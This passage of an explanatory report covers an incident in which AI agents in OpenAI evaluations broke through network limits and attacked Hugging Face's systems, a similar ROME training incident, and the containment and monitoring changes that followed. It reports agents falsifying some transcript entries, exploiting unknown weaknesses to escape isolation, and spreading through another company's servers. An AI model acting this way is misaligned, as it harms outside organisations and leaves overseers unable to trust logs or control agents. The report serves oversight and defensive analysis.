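METR's team had only six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agents produced more than 1,000 pages of analysis, which the investigators struggled to check. The agents also made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. Hugging Face also used AI agents, which reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 log entries in hours instead of the usual days. A person reading one entry per minute would have needed about seven working weeks to read them all.

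A later review also relies on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These cases were small tests and easy to spot, but the team could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors ultimately use.

### Limiting what agents can reach, and watching them more closely

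OpenAI made both kinds of change after the incident:

- **Limits on what agents can reach.** High-risk code now has to run in isolated virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. Agents doing high-risk work cannot connect to the internet directly or through another system, although they may use a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web content.
- **Closer watching.** Automatic monitors now have to check the written reasoning and actions of agents that use tools, in both training and evaluations, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if staff do not respond to an alert.

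Limits work even when nobody notices a problem. They can still fail, as they did in July, when agents found unknown weaknesses. As with the automatic trips in a plant, the two layers have to be independent, and agents that search for gaps will test them constantly.

Closer monitoring can reveal a gap that the designers missed, but someone must still make the right decision in time. Before July, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many agents, but not in these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so its claim is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of attack. Staff had received a warning two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue, so the new rule for pausing may matter more than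 the extra day's notice.

OpenAI also tested a model that reviews some actions before they run, much as Claude Code's auto mode does. In early experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

A third approach is to change how agents behave. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

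The ROME team similarly created training tasks with hidden security problems, along with examples of how to complete them safely. Axios and Live Science report that the team also tightened restrictions on the agent, but the paper mentions only the new training material as a response. If that was the only change, the team would depend on the agent to avoid unsafe actions or on another firewall alert to reveal them.

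The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company then closed the flaws that had let them in and tightened the controls on its servers. A serious alert now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

### What remains undisclosed

The ROME paper does not say on what date the first alert came, how many runs were affected, how long it took to trace the violations to the agent, or whether anyone stopped the training in the meantime. The delay between the first violation and its discovery could have been hours or weeks. Alibaba and the researchers did not immediately reply to questions from The Block.

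OpenAI has published much more, but it has not explained why on-call staff thought they did not need to stop the June run, or why the observations from late May did not lead to an earlier response. It says it is still reviewing how it handled those signals. One of the outside services the agents used also remains unnamed.

METR's investigation does not fill these gaps. It concentrated on 7–13 July, and its terms excluded the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from omissions they point out. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. The account of who at OpenAI received each warning, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.
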